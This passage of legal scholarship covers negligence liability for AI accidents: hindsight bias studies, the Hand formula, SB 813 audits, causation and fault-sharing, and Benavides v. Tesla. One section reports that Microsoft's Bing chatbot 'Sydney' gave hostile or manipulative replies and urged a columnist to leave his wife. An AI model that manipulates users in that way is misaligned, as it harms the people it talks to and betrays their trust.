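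A requirement to describe the full range of a large model's behaviour is too ambitious, because, as Arnold and Toner noted, no set of tests can anticipate every failure. Requiring a representative sample of actual uses is more realistic, but the sample could still miss a referral format that appears once a year. A developer that missed the format but did everything else right would have a good argument that it had taken reasonable care, and the family might lose its case. The presumption against using AI wherever people could get hurt also seems too broad, because it would apply even where the AI makes fewer dangerous mistakes than the people it replaces.

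The effect on incentives is the most promising part of the proposal. At present, a developer can gain from not testing, because a plaintiff then has no bad results to find. Under Rane's rule, the developer would need good results to defend itself. If its tests went badly, publishing the results would prove that it knew about the danger, and withholding them would leave the presumption in place. Its safest course would be to fix the agent and test it again before selling it to a hospital.

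## Why failures look predictable after they happen

The family of the dead cardiac patient may eventually show a jury exactly which test would have exposed the agent's ranking error. By then the missing test will look inexcusable, and the jurors will have to ask why. Perhaps somebody predicted the failure, or perhaps nobody did but a developer making a reasonable effort could have. The failure may also seem obvious only because everyone now knows how it happened.

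Negligence depends mainly on what a reasonable effort would have revealed. An engineer's email warning about unusual referral formats would help to prove that such an effort would have revealed the danger, because a careful company could probably have noticed what one of its employees noticed. But the email wouldn't settle the matter, because large companies write down many worries, most of which come to nothing, and a lawyer who searches the files after a death will find the one that came true.

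### What people knew about two AI systems beforehand

Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells American hospitals a tool that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the tool in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, based on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. At the alert threshold they examined, the tool missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. It scored a patient with sepsis above a patient without it 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. Epic objected that the researchers had not first tuned the tool to their hospital.

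Nobody seems to have predicted that Epic's sepsis tool would miss 67% of sepsis cases in the Michigan study. But medical statisticians had long warned that such tools lose accuracy away from the hospitals that supplied their data, and Epic had built this one on data from three health systems. The Michigan team tested the tool on records the hospital already had. Another large hospital with its own statisticians could have run the same check before relying on the alerts, so the poor accuracy was predictable with reasonable effort. The study did not establish that the tool had harmed anyone, which a plaintiff would still have had to prove.

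Microsoft's Bing chatbot, called "Sydney" during testing, is a harder case. Microsoft released it on 7 February 2023, and some users soon received hostile or manipulative replies. In a two-hour conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could cause the chatbot to depart from its intended tone. Ten days after the release, the company limited sessions to five turns.

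Microsoft had some warning. In 2016 it withdrew an earlier chatbot, Tay, within a day because users got it to produce racist messages. In November 2022 a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney was behaving rudely. The complaint looks damning now because the people who looked for it in February knew what to search for. In November it was one post on a busy forum, and how strong a warning it was depends on how many similar posts Microsoft had received.

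Testers could have tried long conversations, and a limit on their length was simple enough for Microsoft to introduce in days, so a company making a reasonable effort could have expected long sessions to go wrong in some way. It is harder to say whether such a company could have expected the chatbot to declare its love. Anyone can now explain the declaration by pointing to the many stories about infatuated machines in the chatbot's training data, but that explanation came after the event.

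### Black swans

The legal scholar Kolt writes about "algorithmic black swans", adapting a term Nassim Taleb popularised for events with extreme effects that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt means harm to a whole society, such as an AI system disabling critical infrastructure or damaging political institutions. He thinks people struggle to foresee such harm because AI progress is erratic, models can gain abilities suddenly, and developers observe only the abilities they test for. The hospital death is too small to be a black swan in Kolt's sense, however much it surprised the developer.

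Courts should be wary of calling an AI accident a "black swan." One of Kolt's examples from outside AI is the COVID-19 pandemic, but Taleb himself refused to call it a black swan because experts had warned that a pandemic would come. An event can surprise almost everybody and still be predictable. Kolt also doesn't treat unpredictability as an excuse. He wants regulators to anticipate large-scale harm, pursue several unrelated strategies at once in case some fail, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits.

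### Experiments on hindsight

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) illustrates the bias with a voter who in August 2008 gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning and, after he won, concluded that the chance had been at least 80%.

Outcome bias is a separate tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) describes an experiment in which people assessed a surgeon's decision to perform a heart bypass. All of them knew that 8% of patients die from the operation, so the result could not change their view of the odds. Those who heard the operation had failed still rated the decision lower than those who heard it had succeeded.

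Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects negligence verdicts. They showed 76 Stanford undergraduates a slide show about a drawbridge. A third of the students played members of a city committee deciding whether to pay an operator to watch the bridge in winter, when ice and debris might collect under it and cause a flood. The others played jurors, who heard almost identical testimony but also learned that the city had hired nobody and that a flood had damaged a bakery. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood $1 million, so both groups were told to favour the operator only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

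Twenty-four percent of the committee members wanted the operator, while 56.9% of the jurors found the city negligent for not hiring one. The judge warned about half of the jurors that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. Jurors who heard the warning found the city negligent at about the same rate (56.0%) as those who didn't (57.7%), and the difference was not significant.

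These estimates are imprecise. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 54 percentage points for the gap between foresight and hindsight. For the effect of the warning, the interval runs from a 29-point reduction to a 25-point increase, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real benefit from the warning. The setting may also have contributed to the gap, since jurors assign blame, unlike committee members, and Kamin and Rachlinski gave the jurors no instruction on the burden of proof.

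A 1999 experiment by Hastie and colleagues, described by Matt Groebe in The Jury Expert, found a similar gap. Participants considered a railway company that had been ordered to stop running trains. Of those who had to decide before any accident, 33% thought the company should not operate. Others learned that it had kept running trains and that one had crashed and spilled toxins, and 67% of them called its conduct negligent. The average estimate of the chance of an accident was 34% in the first group and 59% in the second.

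Groebe also adapted the Duluth materials for a study. In his study, 41% of the students judging in foresight wanted the operator, and 95% of those in an ordinary trial held the city liable. But the two groups' estimates of the flood's probability did not differ significantly. The jurors may have shown outcome bias, punishing the city for the bad outcome without thinking the flood had been much more likely.

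The best evidence comes from ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, reported by Kneer and Skoczeń in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. In one story, a farmer spends money on her workers' kitchens that she could have spent on flood protection. Some participants read that the river stayed low, and others that a flood killed a worker and his two children. Those who read about the deaths thought the flood had been more likely and the farmer more negligent. The difference was much smaller when the same people judged both endings. Kneer and Skoczeń take this as evidence of a real bias, since people mostly stop judging the cases differently once they can compare them.

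### Judges, and the meaning of "reasonable"

Legal training does not seem to remove the bias. In a 2016 experiment, Oeberst and Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal case, with or without its outcome. The judges who knew the outcome considered the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often, according to the summary in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. Earlier studies of judges had produced mixed results.

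The German judges also rated how foreseeable it was that some kind of harm would occur, and knowing the outcome made no significant difference to this rating. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect that the judges who knew the outcome probably had it in mind when they answered, while the others had to guess what "harm" meant. The result therefore may not show that describing harm more generally, which already helps plaintiffs to establish foreseeability, also protects defendants from hindsight.

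Jurors may also use the word "reasonable" differently from lawyers. Kneer (2022), in *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus*, told people about a shipping company owner considering a plan to have his ships' security systems checked every six months. Before learning what happened, they rated how reasonable the choice was at 5.43 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. Moments later, after learning that one of the ships had hit a rock and spilled oil, the same people rated it 4.09, though they knew that only the outcome had changed.

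Kneer concludes that most people count the result as part of what makes a decision reasonable, so they aren't making a mistake by their own standards. He reached the same conclusion in another experiment that stated the probability of harm in advance. If he is right, a jury could correctly estimate how dangerous the hospital's agent was before the accident and still call the developer unreasonable because the patient died. The judge would have to explain that the legal meaning of "reasonable" excludes the result.

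### What an accident does prove

Some of the change in people's opinions after a failure is justified. Nobes et al. (2023) found that people assign more blame after bad outcomes mainly because they infer more negligence, and asked whether this inference reflects hindsight bias or rational updating.

Suppose that 20% of the firms selling hospital agents are careless. In a given year, 5% of careless firms and 1% of careful ones have a fatal accident. Out of 1,000 firms, 200 are careless and 10 of those have an accident, while 8 of the 800 careful firms have one too. Ten of the 18 firms with accidents are therefore careless. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

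P(careless | accident) = (0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.010 / 0.018 ≈ 56%

If 20% of firms are careless, and careless firms are about five times as likely as careful ones to have an accident, then learning that a firm had an accident should raise the probability that it was careless from 20% to about 56%. Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* applies similar reasoning to law, arguing that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision.

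Despite the 56%, the accident itself was unlikely. Only 1.8% of all the firms had one, and even a careless firm had a 95% chance of getting through the year without one. The accident is informative because the jury doesn't yet know how the firm behaved. If the records then show that the developer ran every test a careful firm would run, it belongs among the careful firms, 1% of which have accidents anyway. A juror who still infers from the patient's death that the tests must have been inadequate is counting the accident twice.

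A civil plaintiff must normally show that a claim is more likely true than not, so 56% would be enough. But if courts accepted such proof, the eight careful firms would pay damages along with the ten careless ones, and their care would have gained them nothing. Judges therefore often tell juries that a bad outcome alone doesn't show negligence. The result also depends heavily on the assumed accident rates. If careful firms had accidents 4% of the time, an accident would raise the probability of carelessness to only about 24%. For a new kind of AI agent, both rates may be unknown.

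Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that it is often rational to see an accident as more predictable once we know it happened. A juror who has seen all the evidence may still be unsure how strongly it pointed towards an accident. If she has misjudged it, the accident suggests that her estimate was too low.

How much she should raise her estimate depends on how unsure she was. The increase should equal the variance of her beliefs about the risk divided by their average. To justify a move from 34% to 59%, the change in the railway experiment, her beliefs would need a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. That is roughly as uncertain as considering every probability from 0% to 100% equally likely. The comparison is rough because the experimental figures are averages over many people, but someone who has just read a detailed case should usually be less uncertain than that.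 Hedden's argument probably justifies part of the shift.

Peters points out that risk estimates made in hindsight could be more accurate than those made in foresight, because people may underestimate dangers that have never materialised. Even then, the more accurate estimate may not count against the developer in court, because a reasonable person would not have made it at the time.

### Dated records and blind experts

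A developer could write down before release which failures it considered, how likely it thought they were, and why it tested for some and not others. The jury could then read what the developer believed instead of reconstructing it. Kneer and Skoczeń's results offer some support for this. Having people estimate the probability beforehand, or consider other possible outcomes, slightly reduced the effect of the outcome on their judgments. Telling people an expert's estimate of how likely the outcome had been beforehand worked best.

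Written records don't remove hindsight bias by themselves. The jurors in the Duluth experiment had a city memorandum, written before the flood, that listed flooding, car accidents and boat collisions among the bridge's dangers. The committee members had read the same memorandum, and most of them still thought the operator wasn't worth the money. After an accident, a jury may treat one line in a long list of risks as proof that the company knew about the danger, so a developer that expects this has a reason to list fewer risks.

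The company also chooses its own probabilities, so a court needs a way to check them. The summary of the German study suggests giving an expert witness only the information the defendant had at the time. In the hospital case, the court could give an engineer the agent's documentation and training data as they stood before release, without mentioning the death, and ask her which tests she would run. If she asked for a test on rare referral formats, her request would be much better evidence than the same recommendation from an expert who had read the investigation. This wouldn't work for a failure as famous as Sydney's, because every suitable expert would already know about it.

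### Changing the trial

A court can also split the trial, so that the jury decides on liability before it hears how badly the plaintiff was hurt. Peters cites a study of real trials in which defendants won 56% of the split trials and 34% of the others. When Groebe's students heard the Duluth case without learning how severe the flood was, 54% held the city liable, compared with 95% in the ordinary version. The 54% was not significantly different from the 41% in foresight, and Groebe concludes that splitting the trial essentially eliminates the bias. That conclusion is too strong, because a real gap of 13 points could easily fail to reach significance in a small study.

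Splitting a trial also seems to work less well when jurors imagine severe damage. In a second experiment, Groebe had some students read about minor flood damage before a split trial, while others read about devastating floods in Nashville. In the first group, 52% found against the city, compared with 76% in the second. Splitting the trial would probably help the hospital agent's developer less than it helped the city of Duluth, because when a family sues over a death, the court can hardly keep the death from the jury.

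Warning jurors earlier would be a cheaper remedy. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, suspected that warnings had failed because jurors heard them after the facts. He gave 132 online participants one of two short cases, and half of them first read an instruction to view the facts as someone who didn't know the outcome. That half put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for the others. No group judged the cases without knowing the outcome, so the instruction may have corrected too little or too much. Timing also may not fully explain why warnings failed, because Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors heard part of theirs before any witness spoke, although after a description of the flood.

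The effect of an instruction also depends on what it asks jurors to do. Peters reviews several experiments in which people showed much less hindsight bias after they had explained how things could have turned out differently. Conklin doubts that courts would let lawyers give jurors written exercises. Defence lawyers can reduce the bias somewhat through their own arguments. In a 1998 mock trial that Peters describes, hindsight raised findings of negligence from 29% to 57%, and a closing speech warning jurors against second-guessing the defendants lowered them to 37%.

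### Changing the legal standard

Christine Jolls, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler have considered changing the rules of liability instead, by requiring "clear and convincing" evidence of negligence rather than proof that it was more likely than not. They admit that this might overcorrect, and Peters thinks it would probably be unfair to plaintiffs. It would be especially hard on the victims of AI accidents, because the developer holds so much of the evidence. A family that could show a 70% probability of carelessness might lose only because the evidence needed to meet the higher standard was on the company's servers.

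Rachlinski has proposed that courts defer more often to customary precautions, which an industry settles on before the accident. This works best where customs are old and independent of the defendant. The customs of AI developers are recent, and a few large companies have set many of them. Strict liability would avoid the problem of judging carelessness in hindsight because the jury would not have to judge carelessness.

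Peters warns against reforms that help only defendants, because other features of the system already favour them. Many jurors distrust people who sue, and most people injured by carelessness never sue. In a Californian study, one in ten patients injured by a doctor's negligence filed a claim. If hindsight bias makes it slightly too easy for patients who sue to win, it may partly make up for the claims that others never file. Removing the bias without increasing the number of claims could weaken deterrence that is already too weak. AI accidents may produce even fewer claims, because victims often don't know that an AI system was involved.

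Peters also doubts that the experiments reproduce a real trial, where jurors hear far more evidence, take the decision more seriously and argue with one another. In the few studies of group discussion he found, talking in groups of three to five reduced the bias slightly. He would therefore begin with changes that don't obviously favour one side, such as requiring unanimous verdicts, letting jurors take notes and explaining the burden of proof at the start. Newer experiments have strengthened the evidence for the bias, but they also mostly test individuals reading short stories, so his doubts about real juries still apply.

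### When nobody can explain the failure

The experiments mostly concern floods and accidents with trains or ships, which anyone can picture. According to Peters, people who learn of a bad outcome rework the earlier facts into a story that leads up to it, and then find other endings hard to imagine. Jurors may not be able to build such a story about a neural network. If the developer's expert testifies that billions of adjustable values jointly produced the patient's rank and that nobody can say why, the death may look like a freak event. The jury could then make the opposite mistake and decide that nobody could have foreseen it. None of these experiments tested this, but it would follow from how the bias seems to work.

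The family's chances may then depend on how vividly it can explain the failure. Conklin cites a study in which computer animations of an accident more than doubled the effect of hindsight, compared with text and a diagram. An expert with access to the model could make the error look obvious by showing the jury how the same patient's referral drops down the list when its format changes. If she had only a log, she might leave the jury confused. The developer would have acted the same way before the accident in both trials, and it usually decides who gets access to the model.

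A failure can also be detected without being explained, so a model's opacity doesn't show that nobody could have known. Epic treated the details of its sepsis tool as proprietary, but the Michigan researchers could test it without them by comparing its scores with what happened to the patients. The hospital agent's developer could likewise have run it on old referrals and checked where the urgent cases landed on the list. This test could have caught the error if the rare format appeared in the records that a careful developer would have used. If the format had never appeared in them, the developer would have a real defence, whether or not the model was opaque.

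## Proving carelessness and cause, and dividing the blame

Suppose the rare referral format did appear in the hospital's old records, so the developer could have found the agent's ranking error by testing. The patient's family would still have to show that skipping this test was careless, since no developer runs every test it can think of. The family would also have to show that the test would probably have saved the patient. If it proved both, the jury would have to divide the loss among the developer, the hospital and perhaps the coordinator who followed the list.

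### The Hand formula

American lawyers often explain carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge came loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank, while the attendant who should have been on board was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of taking a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the loss the accident would cause (L). Omitting the precaution is careless when

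B < P × L

The court decided that the barge needed an attendant during working hours, and made the owner bear part of the loss.

Most precautions make an accident less likely without ruling it out, so P should be how much the precaution lowers the probability. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on a safeguard against an accident that would cost other people $500 million. If the safeguard lowers the probability by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents an expected loss of $0.5 million, and the developer can reasonably leave it out. If it lowers the probability by 1 point, it prevents an expected loss of $5 million, and leaving it out is careless. The break-even point is a reduction of 0.4 points, where the expected benefit equals the $2 million cost.

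Nobody can measure such a small difference by waiting for accidents, because a yearly chance of 0.4% means one accident in 250 years on average. The developer has to estimate the chance of an accident and the share of accidents the safeguard would stop, then multiply the two. If the yearly chance is 1% and the safeguard works half the time, it reduces the chance by 0.5 points, which is worth $2.5 million a year. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year is then narrowly worth buying. But honest experts might put the chance anywhere from 0.3% to 3%, and the share of accidents stopped anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters, which would make the safeguard worth between $375,000 and $11.25 million a year. Each side at a trial can hire an expert from its preferred end of that range, and hindsight bias will tend to pull jurors towards the upper end.

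The formula is more useful when the precaution is cheap, because the parties can disagree widely about the probability of harm and still agree that the precaution should be taken. If a surgeon spent ten minutes a day checking the agent's list, at $200 an hour, the hospital would pay about $12,000 a year. If the loss from a patient's death is $10 million, the check would be worthwhile even if it saved only one patient every 800 years.

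Jurors rarely hear this arithmetic. The judge normally tells them to ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, and the lawyers argue about cost and danger in ordinary words. The family's lawyer chooses which missing precaution to complain about and will look for a cheap one that another company was already using.

### Custom, frameworks and standards

Hand also wrote the best-known decision on industry custom, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Without working radios, their crews missed the forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand held these owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise find an AI developer careless for skipping a cheap test on rare inputs, even if no other developer ran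 one.

Courts can also judge a developer's care against its own published promises. California already requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and the best practices the industry agrees on. An injured person's lawyer can compare this document with what the company did. American courts usually let jurors consider a company's internal rules as evidence but don't treat every departure from them as negligence. If they did, companies would do best to promise very little. Even now, companies have some reason to write vaguely, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to carry out "appropriate" testing. The frameworks also focus on catastrophes, so they would probably be of little use in a lawsuit over harm to one hospital patient.

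Technical standards depend less on a single company's choices, although developers often help to write them. Many, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management, describe how an organisation should manage risk. A company could follow that standard and still sell an agent that ranks some urgent patients too low. Standards matter more when a legislature makes them compulsory. In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred.

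### Audits under California's SB 813

An audit could give jurors an independent view of a developer's precautions. California considered going much further with an early version of Senate Bill 813, which the law firm Pillsbury described as creating a "certification shield". The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and a certified developer would have had an affirmative defence against certain civil claims. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything she alleges.

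The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no such shield. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit performed under one of the law's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in lawsuits over harm that a defendant allegedly caused by developing, modifying or using AI. A developer can show the jury its audit, but the jury can still find the developer careless. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself create liability.

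Audits remain voluntary. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But a state agency has until the start of 2028 to develop the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", so an accident in 2027 could happen before any exist. These organisations may take money from the companies they assess as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but they will still want those companies to hire them again. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

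Under SB 813, an AI audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of the hospital agent's developer might confirm that the company had a testing procedure without checking how the agent ranks cardiac patients. Jurors would have good reason to give it little weight on that question. A more detailed audit could help the family instead, for example if the auditor warned about unusual referrals and the developer did nothing. If audits become common, plaintiffs may also argue that a reasonable developer would have had one, even though the law doesn't require it.

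The final version gives developers less reason to pay for an audit than the early one did. But the early version's shield would have let a private auditor's mistake defeat an injured person's claim, and nobody yet knows how reliable these auditors will be. Treating the audit as evidence seems the better choice for now.

### Proof when the defendant holds the evidence

A plaintiff needs to know what happened inside the system before she can say which precaution was missing. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) worked through three hypothetical accidents to see what an expert witness could prove. They assumed the defendant would hand over its logs, training data and technical documents, though a real defendant might resist doing so.

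In one of their cases, a cleaning robot runs into a pushchair parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours, slightly injuring the baby inside. An expert might discover that the pushchair never appeared in the robot's list of detected objects and that the sensors were working normally, but that could happen for several reasons. The supplier of the vision software might have made the robot less likely to treat things as obstacles, because an earlier version had left too many areas uncleaned. The supplier might have been slow to release a fix, or the city slow to install it. Vandals might have put stickers on the banner to confuse the camera. Or the vision system might have had nothing to do with the collision, because nobody had set the pushchair's brake and it rolled into the robot.

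The defendant could also show that the same robot stops for the same pushchair when the light is slightly different. This should not persuade a jury much, because a robot that stops in nine runs out of ten still hits the pushchair in the tenth, and cleaning robots across a city will encounter many pushchairs.

How much an expert can prove also depends on how the maker designed the system. In the second case, a delivery drone hits a child who runs towards it as it lands. If the drone's software keeps a list of moving obstacles, an expert can check whether the child was on it and then concentrate on either the vision system or the flight controls. If a single network turns the raw sensor data directly into rotor commands, there may be no list to check. A court could fairly count the missing record against the maker, who chose that design.

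In the third case, a school robot adapts to each child it works with and later hits one. By then it no longer behaves as it did when it left the factory, so the maker can argue that it could not have foreseen the change. The child's expert would need records of how the robot had adapted, and preferably a copy of its software from the day of the accident.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that the law should lighten the victim's burden of proof. Their examples show why access to the logs may not be enough. They don't show how often victims would have this problem, because they leave out easier routes to compensation, such as insurance or a contract with the seller. The examples also make the burden look heavier than it would be in an American civil trial, where the baby's lawyer would only have to show that the defendant's carelessness was more likely than not the cause. She could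 do that without ruling out the vandals, as long as she showed they were an unlikely explanation. Courts in some European countries require something closer to certainty, so the proposal is more urgent there.

American courts already let jurors infer carelessness from the accident itself if such accidents do not normally happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". It comes from an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse window onto a man in the street. The rule might apply to a driverless robot that knocks over a parked pushchair in good light, but probably not to a scheduling agent that ranks one patient too low, because agents built by careful developers also make mistakes.

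### Careless omissions that may have changed nothing

Even if the family proves that the developer should have run the missing test, the developer can argue that the patient would have died anyway. For example, the test might not have led to a complete fix, and the agent might still have made the same mistake.

An expert with access to the model could estimate the chance of that. Suppose she runs the patient's referral 1,000 times on the original agent, which ranks the patient too low in 300 of the runs. She then makes the repair that the test would have prompted and tries again, and the error occurs in 60 runs. If the repair never turns a correct ranking into a wrong one, the chance that it would have prevented the original error is

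(300 − 60) / 300 = 80%

This is comfortably more likely than not. If the error had still occurred in 180 runs, the figure would be only 40%, and the family would lose even though the repair would have prevented four in ten errors. To prove from this kind of evidence alone that the lack of a precaution caused her injury, a plaintiff must show that the precaution would have at least halved the risk.

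This can let a careless developer avoid liability. Suppose that the $2 million safeguard would have lowered the chance of the $500 million accident from 5% to 4%. Omitting it was careless, because it would have prevented an expected loss of $5 million. But after an accident, there would be only a 20% chance that the safeguard would have prevented it, so every victim would fail to prove causation and the developer would pay nothing. This happens because the Hand formula uses the percentage-point reduction in risk, here one point, while proof of causation depends on the proportional reduction, here one fifth.

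Evidence about the particular accident can close this gap. If the log shows that the agent failed in exactly the way the safeguard was designed to catch, the 20% average no longer matters. Many American states also let patients recover damages for a lost chance of survival, so a patient who lost a 20% chance might receive 20% of the full damages. Courts have rarely extended this rule beyond medicine. The rule would suit accidents with large AI systems fairly well, because experts can sometimes measure the lost chance by rerunning the model.

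Courts can also shift the burden of proof. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him in the eye. The Supreme Court of California made each hunter prove that he was not responsible. A similar rule for AI would be easiest to justify when the developer could have kept the log the plaintiff needs but chose not to.

### Dividing the loss

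When several parties were careless, American juries usually assign each of them a percentage of the fault. Suppose the jury values the family's losses at $4 million and assigns 50% to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the coordinator. Employers normally pay for their staff's carelessness at work, so the hospital would cover the coordinator's share and owe $2 million, the same as the developer.

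How much the family can collect then depends on state law. Where liability is "several", each defendant pays only its own share, so the family would receive $2 million if the developer were bankrupt. Where it is "joint and several", the family could collect the whole $4 million from the hospital, which would have to seek the other $2 million from the bankrupt developer. The hospital might also have agreed by contract to cover claims against the developer. That can shift the final cost to the hospital, but it doesn't limit what the family can claim.

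Jurors have no equivalent of the Hand formula for choosing the percentages. One consideration is how much the system did by itself. If it only gives advice, the professional who acts on it may bear most of the responsibility, as a doctor often does when the drug's maker has properly warned her. The coordinator's position was quite different from that of a doctor choosing a drug, because she received a finished schedule every morning and had little time to question it.

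### Whom judges and jurors blame

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether judges treat machines and people alike. They gave 967 trial judges in the United States and Canada a short case at training conferences. In the version about fault, a taxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian who had just glanced at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had interfered with either a human driver's vision or the sensors of a fully self-driving car. The researchers told the judges that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

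On average, the judges assigned 52% of the fault to the self-driving taxi and 43% to the human-driven one. In those states, a plaintiff who is more than half to blame recovers nothing. If the pedestrian had lost $10,000, she would have recovered $5,200 if the taxi's share was 52%, but nothing if it was 43%, because she would have been 57% to blame. The gap depended partly on the human driver's name. In the two states where the driver was named, the self-driving taxi's 52% was significantly higher than the shares for Brad (39%) and DeShawn (43%), but not significantly higher than Bonnie's (47%).

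Other judges had to set damages for pain and suffering after a taxi company accepted full liability. For the same injury, they awarded an average of $330,000 when the taxi drove itself and $256,000 when a person drove. The median award was $100,000 in both groups, so the typical judge may not have treated the two cases very differently. The clearest difference was in the share of judges who awarded nothing, which was 6% in the self-driving group and 13% in the other.

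People seem to react differently when a human and a machine share the work. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery asked 30 jury-eligible American adults about 16 crashes in which a self-driving system had told the driver to take over beforehand. They rated who was at fault from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average was 12.5. Other groups of 30 used the same scale with the AI replaced by its developers or by the company that made it, and the averages were 12.5 and 15.4 respectively. Another 35 people judged proximate cause, blame and legal liability separately, and again mostly chose the driver.

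These answers might simply be correct for some of the crashes, because in several of them the driver had been in control for half an hour or more. Avery's bail experiment is more informative because it compares an AI adviser with a human expert who has the same record. In both versions, the adviser recommended bail of $40,000 for a young Black man in a case where $5,000 would have been more usual. The judge followed the recommendation, and the man went to jail because he could not pay. The average answer was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI system, which leans towards blaming the judge, and 46.8 when it was a human expert, which is close to an even split. Avery suspects that people hesitate to blame a machine because they don't think of it as capable of right and wrong, so they shift the blame to the nearest person.

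In a follow-up with 80 people, Avery told half of them about research showing that people struggle to take over from a machine because they become inattentive, lose practice and trust it too much. The average answer was 49.4 in the informed group and 38.3 in the other. The samples were small, and Avery told the informed group outright that such handovers set people up to fail, which is stronger than most judges would put it to a jury. But an expert witness could give jurors the same research. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a report that drivers of partly automated cars can need up to 40 seconds to take control.

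The two sets of results are compatible. Judges blamed a self-driving taxi more than a human driver when the only other party was a pedestrian, while Avery's participants blamed the person who shared a task with the machine. Rachlinski and Wistrich review several earlier experiments on shared control, most of which also found that people blamed the human more, or found no clear difference. Among the exceptions is a study based on a crash much like Uber's in 2018, in which only a bare majority thought the distracted driver should bear full legal responsibility.

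This gives developers a troubling incentive to keep a person formally in charge, even one with little chance of preventing an accident, because doing so may reduce their own share of the blame. In the hospital, blaming the coordinator would mostly move the cost from the developer to her employer, but a driver of a private car has no employer to pay for him.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A federal jury in Miami had to divide blame between a driver and a carmaker in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car struck an SUV parked on the shoulder and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

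In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla owed compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. These sums cover only Tesla's share, so the couple's total losses were about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which courts use to punish especially bad conduct. District Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

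Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In September 2026, the estate and Angulo argued that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash, as Curley reported in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). In November, Tesla urged the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026). The appeal was still pending then.

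Both accounts of the cause could be true. The crash would not have happened if McGee had watched the road, and perhaps he would have watched it if he had trusted Autopilot less. An accident can have several causes under the but-for test. A court can still excuse one careless party if another's later conduct was so extraordinary that it "supersedes" the earlier carelessness. Avery's participants leaned towards saying that the driver's conduct did so. But it is not extraordinary for a driver to look away when the car seems to be driving itself, and preventing this is one of the main problems in designing such a system.

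The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies have asked the appeals court in *Benavides* to reject a duty on carmakers to adopt "non-standard automotive features". Their argument resembles the tug owners' one about radios, although *Benavides* involves product liability, which has its own rules about design. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory ones, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. Three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would be about $128 million.

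The jury's split fits Avery's finding that people put most of the fault on the driver, though a single verdict is weak evidence. If the award survives, it will also show that a company with less than half the fault can owe a very large sum. Tesla would owe about $4.70 in punitive damages for each dollar it owes in compensation.

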